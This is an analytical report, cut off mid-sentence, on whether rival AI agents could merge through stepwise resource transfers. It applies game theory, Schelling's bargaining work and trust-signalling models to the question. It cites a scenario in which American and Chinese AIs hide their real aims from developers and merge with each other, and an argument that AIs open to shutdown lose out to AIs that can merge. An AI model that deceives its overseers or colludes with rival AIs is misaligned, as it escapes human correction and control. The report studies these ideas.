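# Can rival AI agents merge in small steps? Reciprocal concessions and unraveling from the last step

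## What would it mean for rival AI agents to merge, and why is it risky to go first?

A merger of AI agents is a hypothetical arrangement in which two agents with different goals hand their resources to a single agent, the successor, whose goals are a compromise between theirs. Writers on AI safety have discussed the idea since at least 2008. If several very capable AI systems can merge easily, their rivalry might end in one agent with blended aims. Otherwise, they have roughly the tools that rival states have: treaties, trade, threats and war.

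The hard part of merging is handing over resources. When companies merge, a court can force a reluctant party to deliver what it agreed to give up. Two AI agents that answered to no court would have no such enforcement, so whichever gave up its resources first would have to hope that the other followed.

### The proposal

*trade or merge?*, by the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008), starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each side knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but raise their agency costs, the losses that arise when people inside a firm pursue their own aims.

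Dai suggested that AI agents could merge without the agency costs. They would jointly build a third AI that tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, which assign higher numbers to outcomes an agent prefers. They would then transfer all their information and physical assets to the new AI. It would have no private aims to police, and each old agent would need to check its design only once, during construction. Dai judged this much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running.

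Written out for agents A and B, the successor's utility function is

U_successor = w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B

where w, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on A's goals.

Suppose that A wants only paperclips, B wants only thumbtacks, and each holds 100 units of metal. A unit of A's metal makes 0.6 of a paperclip or one thumbtack, while a unit of B's makes one paperclip or 0.6 of a thumbtack. Working alone, A makes 60 paperclips and B makes 60 thumbtacks. Suppose they instead merge into a successor that gives their goals equal weight (w = 0.5). The successor values a unit of A's metal at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 as paperclips and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 as thumbtacks, so it makes thumbtacks. It turns B's metal into paperclips for the same reason. This produces 100 of each, so each agent gets 40 more of the item it wants than it would alone.

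A simple swap of metal would have worked as well, but the two agents would have to keep swapping for as long as they had anything to gain from each other, with a new negotiation and a new chance of cheating each time. Merging avoids this because a successor with the right goals puts each resource to its best use, including resources that nobody had thought of when the agents made the deal. However, merging puts everything at stake in one transaction.

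The paperclip and thumbtack example comes from the essayist Scott Alexander. The AI Alignment Forum reprints his version under the heading *values handshakes*, another name for such mergers. Two superintelligences meet in space, and both can work out that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war. Fighting would waste resources, might leave the winner vulnerable to someone else, and might provoke the loser into scorched-earth revenge. So they replace themselves with an agent that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Alexander preferred this to splitting the universe in two, partly because the merged agent would have no need to trade and partly because it would be united against any third party. But he offered it as an option for superintelligences "that trusted each other", and the example doesn't explain how they would establish that trust.

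Dai returned to the subject in 2019, in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, and drew two conclusions. The first was that efforts to preserve today's legal institutions to protect human property would probably be futile. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that robots far more capable than people would keep the peace among themselves by law, and that the same law would protect human property, but Dai replied that agents that can merge don't need law to keep the peace. The second was that AI systems built to let humans shut them down or change them could apparently not merge with systems that lacked this feature, and would lose ground to rivals that could combine.

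In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, an American and a Chinese AI hide their real aims from their developers and form something like a corporate merger so that neither will defect on the other. They mix hundreds of thousands of copies of themselves into one interdependent entity. A completed merger would prevent defection because no separate party would be left to defect, but the AIs have no such protection while the merger is still under way.

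### Bargaining and enforcement

Rival agents must solve two problems to merge. The bargaining problem is choosing a compromise, meaning a successor and its weights. The enforcement problem is reaching that compromise without either side cheating on the way.

Agreeing on a weight is hard. In the metal example, any weight between 0.375 and 0.625 gives the same good result for both agents, but at w = 0.7 the successor turns all the metal into 160 paperclips, and B, which could have made 60 thumbtacks alone, would never agree. Sometimes no weight is acceptable to both. Dai's *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) describes two AIs that each get 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the universe becomes its favourite object, and nothing otherwise, so they cannot both succeed. A successor that maximises the sum of their utilities will pursue whichever goal is more likely to be achieved,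 even if the margin is tiny. The AI with the less likely goal can foresee this and will refuse to merge. It would want something close to a 50% chance, but an agent that maximises a fixed weighted sum never has reason to prefer a coin toss between two goals to the better of the two.

Differences of belief can cause the same problem. In Dai's second case, two AIs find a locked safe whose contents they value at 3. Trying the lock costs a dollar that would otherwise buy something worth 2. Each AI is 90% sure of its own guess at the combination, and the guesses differ. Each AI acting alone expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying, which is more than 2. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess 45%, expect only 1.35, and leave the safe shut. Both AIs would foresee this and stay separate. Dai concluded that agents may have to merge into something that is irrational by the standards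 of decision theory. This is a real problem for the weighted-sum formula, but less of one for the general idea of a compromise successor.

From here on, suppose that A and B have agreed on equal weights and on every detail of the successor's design. The only remaining problem is enforcement.

In 2008, Dai suggested that minds unable to build a successor might instead rewrite their own goals to match a common utility function. Dai thought this should work just as well, provided that someone, such as a trusted third party, could verify and enforce the agreement. But groups of minds would combine into larger groups until only two were left, and Dai asked who would then act as the third party. Two rivals with nobody above them have this problem from the start.

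### One transfer, two possible games

Suppose A and B try to merge in a single transfer. Each either hands over its 100 units to the successor or defects, meaning it keeps its units and still benefits from what the other hands over.

Suppose B hands over its metal and A defects by keeping its own. The successor is exactly the one they agreed on, but it has only B's metal to work with. That metal makes more paperclips than thumbtacks, so under equal weights the successor turns all of it into paperclips. A now has 100 paperclips from the successor and 60 from the metal it kept, while B has nothing. A did not have to seize or corrupt anything, and carefully inspecting the successor's design did not protect B, because the successor worked as designed.

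Measured as gains and losses against not merging at all, with A's payoff first in each cell, the possibilities are these:

| | B hands over | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A hands over** | 40, 40 | −60, 100 |
| **A defects** | 100, −60 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If B cooperates, A gets 100 by defecting and 40 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 0 by defecting and loses 60 by cooperating. The same holds for B, so two agents with these preferences both defect, and each gets 0 instead of 40.

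The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran an experiment on such a game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to inform on each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) tells a simpler story that is closer to a merger. Bill has a blue cap and would like a red one, Rose has a red cap and would like a blue one, and both would rather have two caps than one. Each can give their cap away or keep it. Both gain from a swap, but each does better by keeping their own cap, whatever the other does. A merger in one transfer is the same game, except that each agent decides whether to give away everything it owns instead of a cap.

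Not every agent would want the 160 paperclips, however. An agent might give some weight to its partner's goals, or dislike ending up as the one that broke the deal. Suppose that for such an agent a successful betrayal is worth only 20, less than the 40 from an honest merger. If both agents are like this, the table changes in two cells:

| | B hands over | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A hands over** | 40, 40 | −60, 20 |
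| **A defects** | 20, −60 | 0, 0 |

Now the best choice depends on what the other does. A does better by handing over if B hands over (40 against 20) and by defecting if B defects (0 against −60). Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt, after a story of hunters who can catch a stag only together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives two hunters 2 each if they cooperate, while a hunter who plays safe gets 1 whatever the other does and one who goes after the stag alone gets 0.

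A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. According to Wikipedia's *Stag hunt*, the prisoner's dilemma has one Nash equilibrium, mutual defection, while the stag hunt (an assurance game) has two: mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Agents in an assurance game can therefore complete a merger without an enforcer, but they can also fail to if each suspects that the other will hold back.

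Whether a merger in one transfer is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends on whether the agents prefer the joint successor to taking everything. An agent is "benign" here if it prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other, and "hostile" if it prefers to exploit. A benign agent may still care nothing for humans and want to fill the universe with thumbtacks, since the term describes only how it prefers to treat the other agent.

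An agent knows its own type and has to guess at the other's. Let A go first, in full view of B. A benign B will answer by handing over its own metal, since 40 beats 20, and a hostile B will keep it, since 100 beats 40. If A's trust, the probability it gives to B being benign, is p, then going first is worth

40p − 60(1 − p) = 100p − 60

which is positive only if p is above 0.6. A's own character makes no difference to this sum, because once A has handed everything over, only B has a choice left. Two benign agents that each put the other's chance of being benign at one half would both decline to start, and a merger that both wanted, and that both would have completed, would not happen. Nor is a simultaneous exchange a way out. Against a hostile agent, handing over on the count of three costs exactly what going first costs.

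### The claim and the objection

The difficulty depends on three assumptions, which we accept for now. No outside enforcer can punish a defector or compensate its victim. Neither agent can bind itself perfectly, so A cannot prove to B that it will hand over its metal once B has done so. And transfers cannot be reversed. The problem shrinks if any of these assumptions is dropped. For example, the agents could program the successor to make only thumbtacks until A's metal arrives, so that A would gain nothing by defecting. But this is a form of self-binding, and it works only if A cannot tamper with the successor in the meantime and B can be sure of that. Writers disagree about how far advanced AI agents would be able to bind themselves in such ways.

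Some think rivals could merge even without them, by handing over their resources in many small steps. The economist Thomas Schelling recommended dividing risky exchanges in this way, so that the victim of a betrayal at any one step loses little. Each step a rival honours might also be evidence that it is benign, and so build the trust that a single large transfer would need from the start.

The steps must end, however. After the last irreversible transfer, neither agent has anything left to withhold, so nothing deters a hostile agent from defecting on that transfer. If both agents foresee this, neither has a reason to cooperate on the step before it, or on the one before that. By this reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, cooperation unravels from the last step to the first, and the merger never starts.

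## How would breaking a merger into small steps make it safer?

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, pointed out that people sometimes need to make a promise but cannot make it credible. A kidnapper wants to release a prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly promise not to inform. But a freed prisoner has every reason to inform, and both of them know it. Schelling suggested that the prisoner commit a crime in front of the kidnapper, so that each could incriminate the other. Companies can make credible promises more easily. No firm wants to be sued, but its creditors' ability to sue lets it borrow.

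Two AI agents with no court above them are in the prisoner's position, but they have the advantage of being able to trade in small steps. An agent can hand over a tenth of its metal, whereas a kidnapper has to release a prisoner all at once.

### Schelling's argument

Suppose two parties each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second will be tempted to keep the money, since the other party has already sent its million. Each expects this of the other, so neither pays. Schelling proposed that they divide the sum into small contributions and take turns. If each contribution is $10,000, a party that is cheated can stop at once and lose $10,000 instead of a million.

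Schelling drew two conclusions from this example. First, small steps limit the loss from betrayal. This follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds whatever the other party wants or believes. Second, small steps deter betrayal, because a party that cheats on an early instalment forfeits all the later ones. Schelling argued that many agreements hold only because both sides expect future agreements that cheating would destroy, and value them above what they could gain by cheating now. When one large deal is divided into parts, the later instalments give both parties the same reason not to cheat, even if they will never make another deal.

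Schelling wrote that each party could keep the other "on short tether to the finish". This is true of the size of the possible loss, since the last instalment puts no more at risk than the first, but not of deterrence, because after the last instalment there is nothing left to withhold from a party that cheats.

In the essay, which he reprinted as a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling also recommended practice bargains. Two parties with a large issue to settle can look for minor ones to settle first. These small deals matter mainly because they lead each side to expect that the other understands the long-run value of good faith and knows that its partner understands it too. They also make it easier to open the large negotiation. Proposing a deal can make a party look overeager, but a history of successful bargains gives it an obvious reason to expect the other to meet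 it halfway. Schelling worried that if the Cold War powers settled every smaller issue and left only the final disposition of territory and weapons, they might find it hard even to begin talking about that. By the same logic, two AI agents might benefit from trading small amounts of metal before either proposes a merger.

### A merger in ten steps

In the metal example, the giver loses 0.6 for every unit handed over and the receiver gains 1. With a single transfer, each agent would therefore gain 40 if both merged honestly, but if one betrayed the other, the betrayer would gain 100 and the victim would lose 60.

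Suppose the agents instead merge in ten steps. At each step, both are supposed to hand 10 units to the successor, and if either defects, the other stops for good. When both hand over their units, each gains 10 − 6 = 4, so ten steps still gain each agent 40. If only one does, it loses 6 and the defector gains 10.

The victim's position is better than this suggests, because it keeps what it gained from earlier steps. A betrayal on the first step leaves it 6 worse off than if it had never started, and one on the second step leaves it 2 worse off. From the third step on, the victim comes out ahead, because it has gained at least 8 from the earlier steps and loses 6 to the betrayal.

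This greatly reduces the trust that an agent needs before it will start. Let A go first in every step, and let p again be the probability it gives to B being benign. A benign B follows every time, since matching a concession is worth 4 to it and exploiting one only 2, and A ends up with 40. The worst a hostile B can do is to defect on the very first step. So this policy is worth at least

40p − 6(1 − p) = 46p − 6

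to A, which is positive if p is above about 0.13. In a single transfer, p had to be above 0.6.

The deterrent, by contrast, depends on how much of the merger is left. If a hostile agent has m steps left, including the current one, and expects both sides to complete them all, it expects to get 4m by continuing to the end and 10 by defecting now.

| Steps left | Gain from finishing honestly | Gain from defecting now |
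|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 10 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 10 |

A hostile agent does better by continuing as long as at least three steps remain. With two left, continuing would gain it only 8, so it would rather take the 10. Cutting the merger into a hundred steps would shrink the last two steps to one unit each, but the agent would still do better by not continuing once it reached them.

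The table also leaves out the plan of cooperating nine times and defecting on the tenth. Against a partner that suspects nothing, this earns 9 × 4 + 10 = 46, more than the 40 from an honest merger. A partner that suspects this plan has reason to doubt that it will get the gains in the middle column, and it could then start to doubt cooperation at earlier steps too.

### Where the arithmetic could fail

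Stopping for good after a betrayal hurts the victim too. If B defects on the third step, seven more steps worth 28 to each agent are still on offer, and A will be tempted to forgive. If B expects forgiveness, it has no reason to behave. Schelling discussed a similar problem with foreign aid. Recipients may doubt a donor's threat to end all aid over any misuse, because carrying it out would hurt both sides. The donor is easier to believe if it answers each small misuse with a small cut, and it can prove its point early with little loss. In the merger, A could refuse to go on until B delivers the missing 10 units. Delivering them reduces B's gain from that step by 6, to 10 − 6 = 4, the same as it would have gained by being honest. B has good reason to deliver, since 6 is much less than the 28 it could gain from the remaining steps.

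Dividing the deal into small steps can also help an agent cheat. Schelling noted that someone facing one large threat can advance in increments too small to trigger it. An agent that handed over 9.8 units each time instead of 10 might never give its partner a clear reason to stop. The partner needs to be able to measure each transfer, and the two need to agree beforehand on how large a shortfall counts as a betrayal, even if the threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

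A more serious worry is that the figure of 6 depends on every unit A still holds being safe. If the first 50 units A handed over included whatever it used to guard the other 50, a hostile B could take far more than one step's worth. The limit on losses holds only if an agent that has given up half of its resources can still protect the rest.

### Exchange between software agents

In *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems*, the computer scientists Sandholm and Lesser (1995) turned piecemeal exchange into a method for programs that trade with each other. Such a method was useful because a shopping agent can vanish by killing its own process, and its victim can't sue without knowing which person or company the agent was working for (Sandholm 1999, *eMediator*). Escrow companies offered to hold the payment until the buyer had received the goods,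 but they charged about 5% of the price.

Under the method, the seller and buyer take turns, with the seller delivering some of the goods and the buyer paying some of the price. At every point, each side must expect to get more by continuing the exchange than by leaving with what it already has. Sandholm calls a sequence of deliveries that meets this condition safe. Following a safe sequence is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by deviating at any point in the game.

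For example, suppose A sells B 100 files for 80. Each file costs A 0.6 to produce and is worth 1 to B, so A will make 80 − 60 = 20 on the whole deal and B will make 100 − 80 = 20. Neither side has a reason to leave as long as it is ahead by no more than the 20 it would make by finishing. B is ahead by the value of the files it has received minus what it has paid, and A is ahead by the payments it has received minus its costs so far.

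Despotovic and Aberer, in *Trust-Aware Delivery of Composite Goods*, write the rule as two bounds on what the buyer should have paid at any point:

lowest safe payment = value to the buyer of goods delivered + price − value to the buyer of all the goods

highest safe payment = cost to the seller of goods delivered + price − cost to the seller of all the goods

The highest and lowest safe payments determine how much A can safely deliver at once. Before A has delivered anything, the highest safe payment is 0 + 80 − 60 = 20, so B can pay 20 in advance. A can then deliver files until the lowest safe payment reaches 20, which happens at 40 files. The highest safe payment is then 24 + 80 − 60 = 44, so B can pay another 24 and A can deliver 24 more files. In the next round, A can deliver 14. Each delivery can be as large as 40% of the remaining files, because each remaining file will produce a joint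 gain of 0.4.

The same limit applies to the merger. An agent with r units left to hand over expects to get 0.4r from finishing, and it gets x by defecting on a step of x units. A step therefore deters defection only if x is at most 0.4r. The agents could start with a step of 40 units, then take one of 24, then one of 14.

This conflicts with the advice to start small. Deterrence is strongest at the beginning, when a defector has the most to lose, so two agents that were sure of each other's calculations could safely make their first step the largest. But a victim of betrayal on a 40-unit step would lose 24 instead of 6. An agent that was unsure what its rival wanted, or whether its rival had done the calculation, would have reason to start with a much smaller step than the formula allows.

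Some resources don't divide neatly. If 50 of A's units form a single block, such as a data centre that only one party can control at a time, A cannot safely hand over the block at any point, because the limit is 40 even at the start. The order of delivery also matters when items differ in cost and value. Sandholm and Lesser gave a fast algorithm for finding a safe order, if one exists, when the items are independent. When the value of one item depends on which others the buyer has, as it would with an AI agent's chips, power supply and software, no algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time, so the computing time can become impractical as the number of items rises.

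### The last delivery

The two bounds get closer as the exchange goes on, because the distance between them is the joint gain still to come. When A has delivered everything, both bounds equal the price. With 99 of the 100 files delivered, the highest safe payment is 79.4. If B has paid that much and A sends the last file, B can keep the remaining 0.6, but if B pays the full 80 first, A can save 0.6 by not producing the file. The 99th file is narrowly unsafe too, so the file sale becomes unsafe with two files to go, just as the merger does with two steps to go.

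According to Despotovic and Aberer, whoever makes the last delivery does better by leaving before making it. The remedy is to give that party something to lose outside the exchange if it defects. A trader who expects to do business again, perhaps with other people, has a reputation to protect. Sandholm's planning program takes as input how much gain the buyer and seller would each give up to avoid damaging their reputations, and uses those amounts to look for a safe sequence.

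The penalty for cheating needn't be large. In the file sale, a penalty slightly above 0.6 is enough to deter the party that delivers last. In the ten-step merger, a party that defects on the last step gets 10 instead of 4, so a penalty just over 6 would deter it and make all the earlier steps safe as well. A merger in one transfer would need a penalty of more than 60. Where some outside penalty exists, the main benefit of small steps may be that the penalty can be much smaller.

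In a world with many AI agents, an agent that defected by keeping its last 10 units might find that nobody would merge or trade with it again. If the two merging agents are the only powerful ones left, a bad reputation wouldn't hurt the defector. Sandholm and Wang's *(Im)possibility of Safe Exchange Mechanism Design* studies other arrangements, including a third party that steps in only if the exchange fails, but the last two rivals would have nobody to fill that role.

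Despotovic and Aberer offer another way past an unsafe delivery, which is to accept the risk if the partner is trustworthy enough. They assume that a dishonest buyer will wait for the most profitable moment to leave. A seller that would gain G from the whole deal, thinks the buyer honest with probability p, and will settle for an expected gain of U can then deliver an item outside the safe bounds if the item's cost is no more than

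(G − U) / (1 − p)

A seller who stands to gain 20, is willing to accept an expected gain of 10, and is 80% sure of the buyer could risk an item that cost it 50. If the seller is only 50% sure, the limit falls to 20. In an online market, the seller can estimate p from the buyer's record with other people. Two rival AI agents might have no such record and would have to judge each other by their behavior during the merger.

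## Can small concessions show that a rival is trustworthy?

Suppose A hands over its first 10 units of metal and B matches them. A benign B would do that, but so might a hostile B that was waiting to take more later. A learns something about B only if a hostile agent would have been less likely than a benign one to match.

A costly signal is an act that is informative because a hostile agent would lose too much by imitating it. The act can be informative even if an honest agent loses less by it, or nothing.

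### Kydd's reassurance game

The political scientist Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, asked when two states that want to cooperate can prove it to each other. He had Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions at the end of the Cold War in mind and developed the argument further in a 2005 book. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe the game in full, with payoffs that are easy to work with.

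Two players meet twice. In each round they choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Each player is either benign or hostile and knows its own type. It thinks the other is benign with probability t, which is the trust that earlier examples called p. In the second round the payoffs are:

| Outcome for the player | Benign type | Hostile type |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 2/3 |
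| It exploits the other | 2/3 | 1 |
| Both defect | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The other exploits it | 0 | 0 |

The first round has the same payoffs as the second, multiplied by a number α, so it matters half as much when α is 0.5 and twice as much when α is 2. Between the rounds, each player sees what the other did and revises its trust.

In the second round, a hostile player always defects, since that earns it 1/3 more whatever its partner does. Compared with defecting, cooperating earns a benign player 1/3 more if its partner cooperates and 1/3 less if its partner defects. So it cooperates if it thinks its partner is at least 50% likely to cooperate. If trust starts below 1/2, the first round has to raise it to at least 1/2 for benign players to cooperate in the second.

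### How the types separate

Suppose benign players cooperate in the first round and hostile players defect, so that their actions reveal their types. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium. It can last only if neither type would gain by acting like the other.

A hostile player that cooperates in the first round gives up α/3, whatever its partner does. In return, its partner will take it for benign. With probability t the partner really is benign and will cooperate in the second round, and the hostile player can then exploit it for 1 instead of getting 1/3 from mutual defection. On average this is worth 2t/3. The hostile player will therefore not bother to imitate if

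α/3 ≥ 2t/3, which means α ≥ 2t

A benign player that cooperates in the first round gains α/3 if its partner is benign and loses α/3 if its partner is hostile. Its expected cost is

(1 − t) × α/3 − t × α/3 = α(1 − 2t)/3

Its reward is again 2t/3, since with probability t it will get 1 from mutual cooperation in the second round instead of 1/3. So it takes the risk if

α(1 − 2t)/3 ≤ 2t/3, which means α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t)

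for t below 1/2. When t is 1/2 or more, the expected cost is zero or negative, and a benign player will cooperate at any stakes.

Both types seek a reward worth 2t/3, but the benign type gives up less to get it. The two types lose the same amount if a partner exploits them. If the partner cooperates, only the hostile type forgoes a gain by not exploiting it. The benign type will therefore always accept higher first-round stakes than the hostile type, and any α between their two limits separates them.

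| Trust (t) | Hostile types stop imitating at α = | Benign types stop cooperating above α = |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0204 |

The range exists whenever t is above zero, but its width is 4t²/(1 − 2t), so it shrinks much faster than trust does.

### When the stakes are too low or too high

If α is below 2t, imitation pays. What happens then depends on how much the players trust each other to begin with.

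When t is at least 1/2, both types cooperate in the first round, and hostile players defect in the second. This is a pooling equilibrium, meaning that the types act alike in the first round, so nobody learns anything from it. Benign players still cooperate in the second round because they trusted enough to do so from the start, and some of them are exploited at full stakes.

When t is below 1/2, hostile players in equilibrium imitate benign ones only some of the time. If they always did, a concession would not change trust, so benign players would defect in the second round and the imitators would have conceded for nothing. If they never did, a concession would prove good intentions, and every hostile player would want to make one. At t = 1/3, for example, hostile players can imitate at most half the time, because otherwise most concessions would come from them. Benign players respond to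 a concession by cooperating in the second round with a probability below 1, which limits the reward for imitating.

If t is below 1/2 and α is above 2t/(1 − 2t), both types defect in both rounds. Cooperating in the first round is too risky for benign players, so two of them can meet without learning that they want the same thing.

Mutual defection in both rounds is an equilibrium at any values of t and α, because a player that expects the other to defect no matter what only loses by conceding. Kydd set this equilibrium aside, arguing that players who trust each other enough would not settle on defection when cooperation leaves both better off. That seems reasonable for players who can talk beforehand, as two AI agents negotiating a merger presumably could. Still, Kydd's game proves only that benign rivals can reassure each other.

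### A safe concession may be a cheap one

Small steps limit the loss from betrayal, but a concession small enough to be safe may also be cheap enough to imitate.

Suppose A and B agree to hand over 10 units each as a test and then the remaining 90 all at once. A hostile B loses 6 by handing over its 10 units instead of keeping them. If A takes this as proof of good faith, B can then keep its last 90 units and gain 90 from A's. B will go through with the test if it thinks there is more than a 1 in 15 chance that it will deceive A. If it does, A gains 4 from the test and loses 54 on the main transfer, so A ends up 50 worse off than if it had never started.

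A bigger test does not always solve the problem. In Yoder and Haynes's payoffs, the two types compete for the same reward. In the metal example, a hostile agent can gain 100 from betraying a single transfer of 100 units, while a benign one can gain only 40 from completing it. A hostile agent may therefore be willing to risk more than a benign one. Kydd's central result, from 2000, is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation.

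To see when this holds for a merger, suppose each agent has x spare units that it can use for a test before the merger. Schelling's practice bargains would be tests of this kind. Both agents decide simultaneously whether to hand over their spare units, and if either defects there is no merger. A hostile agent gives up 0.6x by cooperating in the test. A benign agent gives up (0.6 − 0.8t)x on average, because it prefers an honest exchange to a successful betrayal.

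If the merger is a single transfer, a hostile agent's expected reward for passing the test is 100t and a benign agent's is 40t. The test must then satisfy

100t/0.6 ≤ x ≤ 40t/(0.6 − 0.8t)

Both conditions can be satisfied by the same x only if t is at least 0.45. At exactly 0.45, the agents would need to make the merger safe with a test of 75 units, three quarters of the merger's size.

If the merger instead takes ten steps of 10 units, a hostile agent that has passed the test can earn at most 46, not much more than a benign agent's 40. The left-hand side of the condition falls to 46t/0.6, and some test now works whenever t is above about 0.1. At t = 0.2, a test of 16 to 18 units would deter hostile agents but not benign ones. With a single transfer, deterring hostile agents would take 33 units, far more than a benign agent would risk.

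Small steps therefore help with reassurance by reducing how much an impostor can take after passing a test. They make poor tests themselves. At t = 0.2, the test has to be larger than any of the steps that follow it.

If the agents skip the test and go straight to ten equal steps, a hostile B would match A step after step, just as a benign B would, so A would learn almost nothing about B. As long as the steps stay equal, a late betrayal would still leave A ahead. But A might treat nine honest steps as evidence that B is benign and drop its guard, for example by giving up the defences around its remaining metal.

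### How fast should the stakes rise?

One compromise is to begin with small concessions and enlarge them as trust grows. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who jointly decide how much is at stake over time, while each can cooperate with or betray the other. Neither knows at first whether the other is a good partner. In Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment*, the most efficient equilibria generally start small and build up. Good partners quickly become distinguishable from bad ones, and two good partners can establish cooperation however pessimistic they were at the start.

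Rising stakes, though, give a hostile agent a reason to wait. Suppose it is sure its partner will cooperate on both this step and the next. By waiting one step, it gives up 0.6 for each unit in this step but can then seize all of the next one. It gains by waiting whenever the next step is more than 60% as large as this one, so it will wait through any sequence of equal or rising steps. It gains nothing by waiting in the safe sequence of 40, 24 and 14 units from the file-sale calculation, because each step there is only about 60% as large as the one before.

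Starting small can expose a hostile agent early only because that agent also doubts its partner. If it thinks its partner is probably hostile, it might as well take what it can now, because the larger steps may never come. The same distrust makes benign agents reluctant to begin.

Watson's two papers make different assumptions about what the partners can do once they have begun. After an honest first exchange, two agents trust each other more and would both like to speed up. A hostile agent that foresees this has more reason to behave well at first, since the big steps will arrive sooner. If the partners can commit to a schedule, they can rule this out in advance. In the 1999 paper, Watson required that the plan pass a strong test of whether the partners would want to renegotiate it. The partners still start small, but hostile agents no longer separate quickly from honest ones. Two AI agents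 that cannot bind themselves would have trouble sticking to a slow timetable once both wanted a faster one.

### The offensive realists' objection

International relations scholars known as offensive realists hold that states can almost never be sure of each other's intentions and so have to prepare for the worst. If they are right, rival AI agents may face the same problem.

Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, pointed out that a state that wants to show peaceful motives must often make itself more vulnerable to an aggressor. He argued that showing them is no easier when defence has the advantage over attack, even though a state could then disarm somewhat and remain safe. Where defence works best, aggressive states buy defensive weapons too, so buying them doesn't show that a state is peaceful, and it has to make very large concessions to reveal its motives. He concluded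 that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offensive and defensive forces can be told apart and neither has the advantage.

Sebastian Rosato argues in *Intentions in Great Power Politics* that great powers can rarely if ever be confident that their peers are benign, because the information they would need is so hard to get. He applies this even to cases that others describe as mutual trust, such as Britain and the United States between 1895 and 1906.

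Yoder and Haynes call the objection a "Goldilocks problem". When states are insecure, a cooperative gesture is too dangerous even for a benign state, and when they are secure, hostile states make the gesture too. Offensive realists think the conditions in between rarely occur.

Kydd replies that the players can usually choose the stakes. If they trust each other less, they can start with smaller ones. He concluded in 2005 that benign states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". With the payoffs in the table above, he is right. Rational players cannot assume the worst about a partner that has just done something a hostile player would not do, and Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism is incoherent as a theory of rational states.

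But the realists' case is stronger in practice than in logic. At t = 0.1, a first round worth 0.19 of the second is small enough that hostile players would cooperate to look benign, while one worth 0.26 is too risky for benign players. At t = 0.01, the players would have to get the stakes right to within about 2%. They would also have to know each other's payoffs and levels of trust with similar accuracy, which is hard when the problem is that they don't know each other's preferences. In laboratory tests, too, benign pairs cooperated less when initial trust was low. The metal example shows that when a hostile agent gains more from betrayal than a benign one gains from cooperation, the range of workable stakes can disappear.

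### When the rival is getting stronger

In Kydd's game, the players have the same opportunities in both rounds, and only the size of the stakes changes. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) instead considers a state whose power is growing. While the state is weak, it has to get along with stronger states whatever its aims. A hostile state has a further reason to behave well, since revealing its aims early could provoke others into stopping its rise. Its good behaviour now is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave later. Yoder gives the example of American observers in the early 2000s, who saw little sign that China wanted to overturn the international order but knew that China would have had reason to hide such aims if it had them.

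The same could happen in a merger. Suppose B still has 50 units to hand over and is building new factories outside the merger, while A is building none. B's concessions would then be weak evidence of good faith, since B may only be waiting until it can take A's remaining metal by force.

Yoder proposed a partial remedy in *Hedging for Better Bets*. A declining state can adopt limited containment, short of war. This reduces what a hostile rival would gain by pretending to be friendly, so fewer hostile rivals pretend, and friendly behaviour becomes better evidence that a rival is friendly. For A, hedging might mean guarding its remaining metal closely throughout the merger, even while B is behaving perfectly. A needs to do this anyway to limit its losses, and it would also make B's good behaviour more informative.

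### Signals that give the rival nothing

Handing over metal is an awkward way for an agent to show that it is trustworthy, because doing so leaves it vulnerable to the receiver. Could it show this in some other way?

Yoder draws on a distinction between tying hands and sinking costs. A leader ties their hands by making a public promise that would be humiliating to break, which is a burden only if they mean to break it. A state that spends money on fortifications sinks a cost, because the money is gone whether or not the state is honest. Yoder finds that the main ways for states to signal peaceful intentions involve sunk costs, which makes even peaceful states reluctant to use them. By contrast, a state that wants to look tough can often tie its hands without giving anything up. Two AI agents that could reliably tie their hands would already have solved most of their enforcement problem, so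 under this report's assumptions they are left with sunk costs.

In *Cooperation investments*, Lie-Panis and Hilbe model a sunk cost that gives the other party nothing to exploit. People often prepare for cooperation before it starts, for instance by learning a partner's language. In the model, an actor can incur a cost k at the outset to reduce the cost of returning favours later. Actors differ in their discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that they give to a payoff one period later. Patient actors want to return favours so that others will keep trusting them, while impatient ones accept the first favour and don't return it.

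If others can see the investment, it can reveal who is patient. An impatient actor compares k with the one favour it could steal, while a patient one compares it with a long series of exchanges. Suppose a favour is worth 1, returning it costs 0.5 after the investment, and the discount factors are 0.75 and 0.25. An impatient actor will then invest only if k is at most 0.25, and a patient one will invest up to

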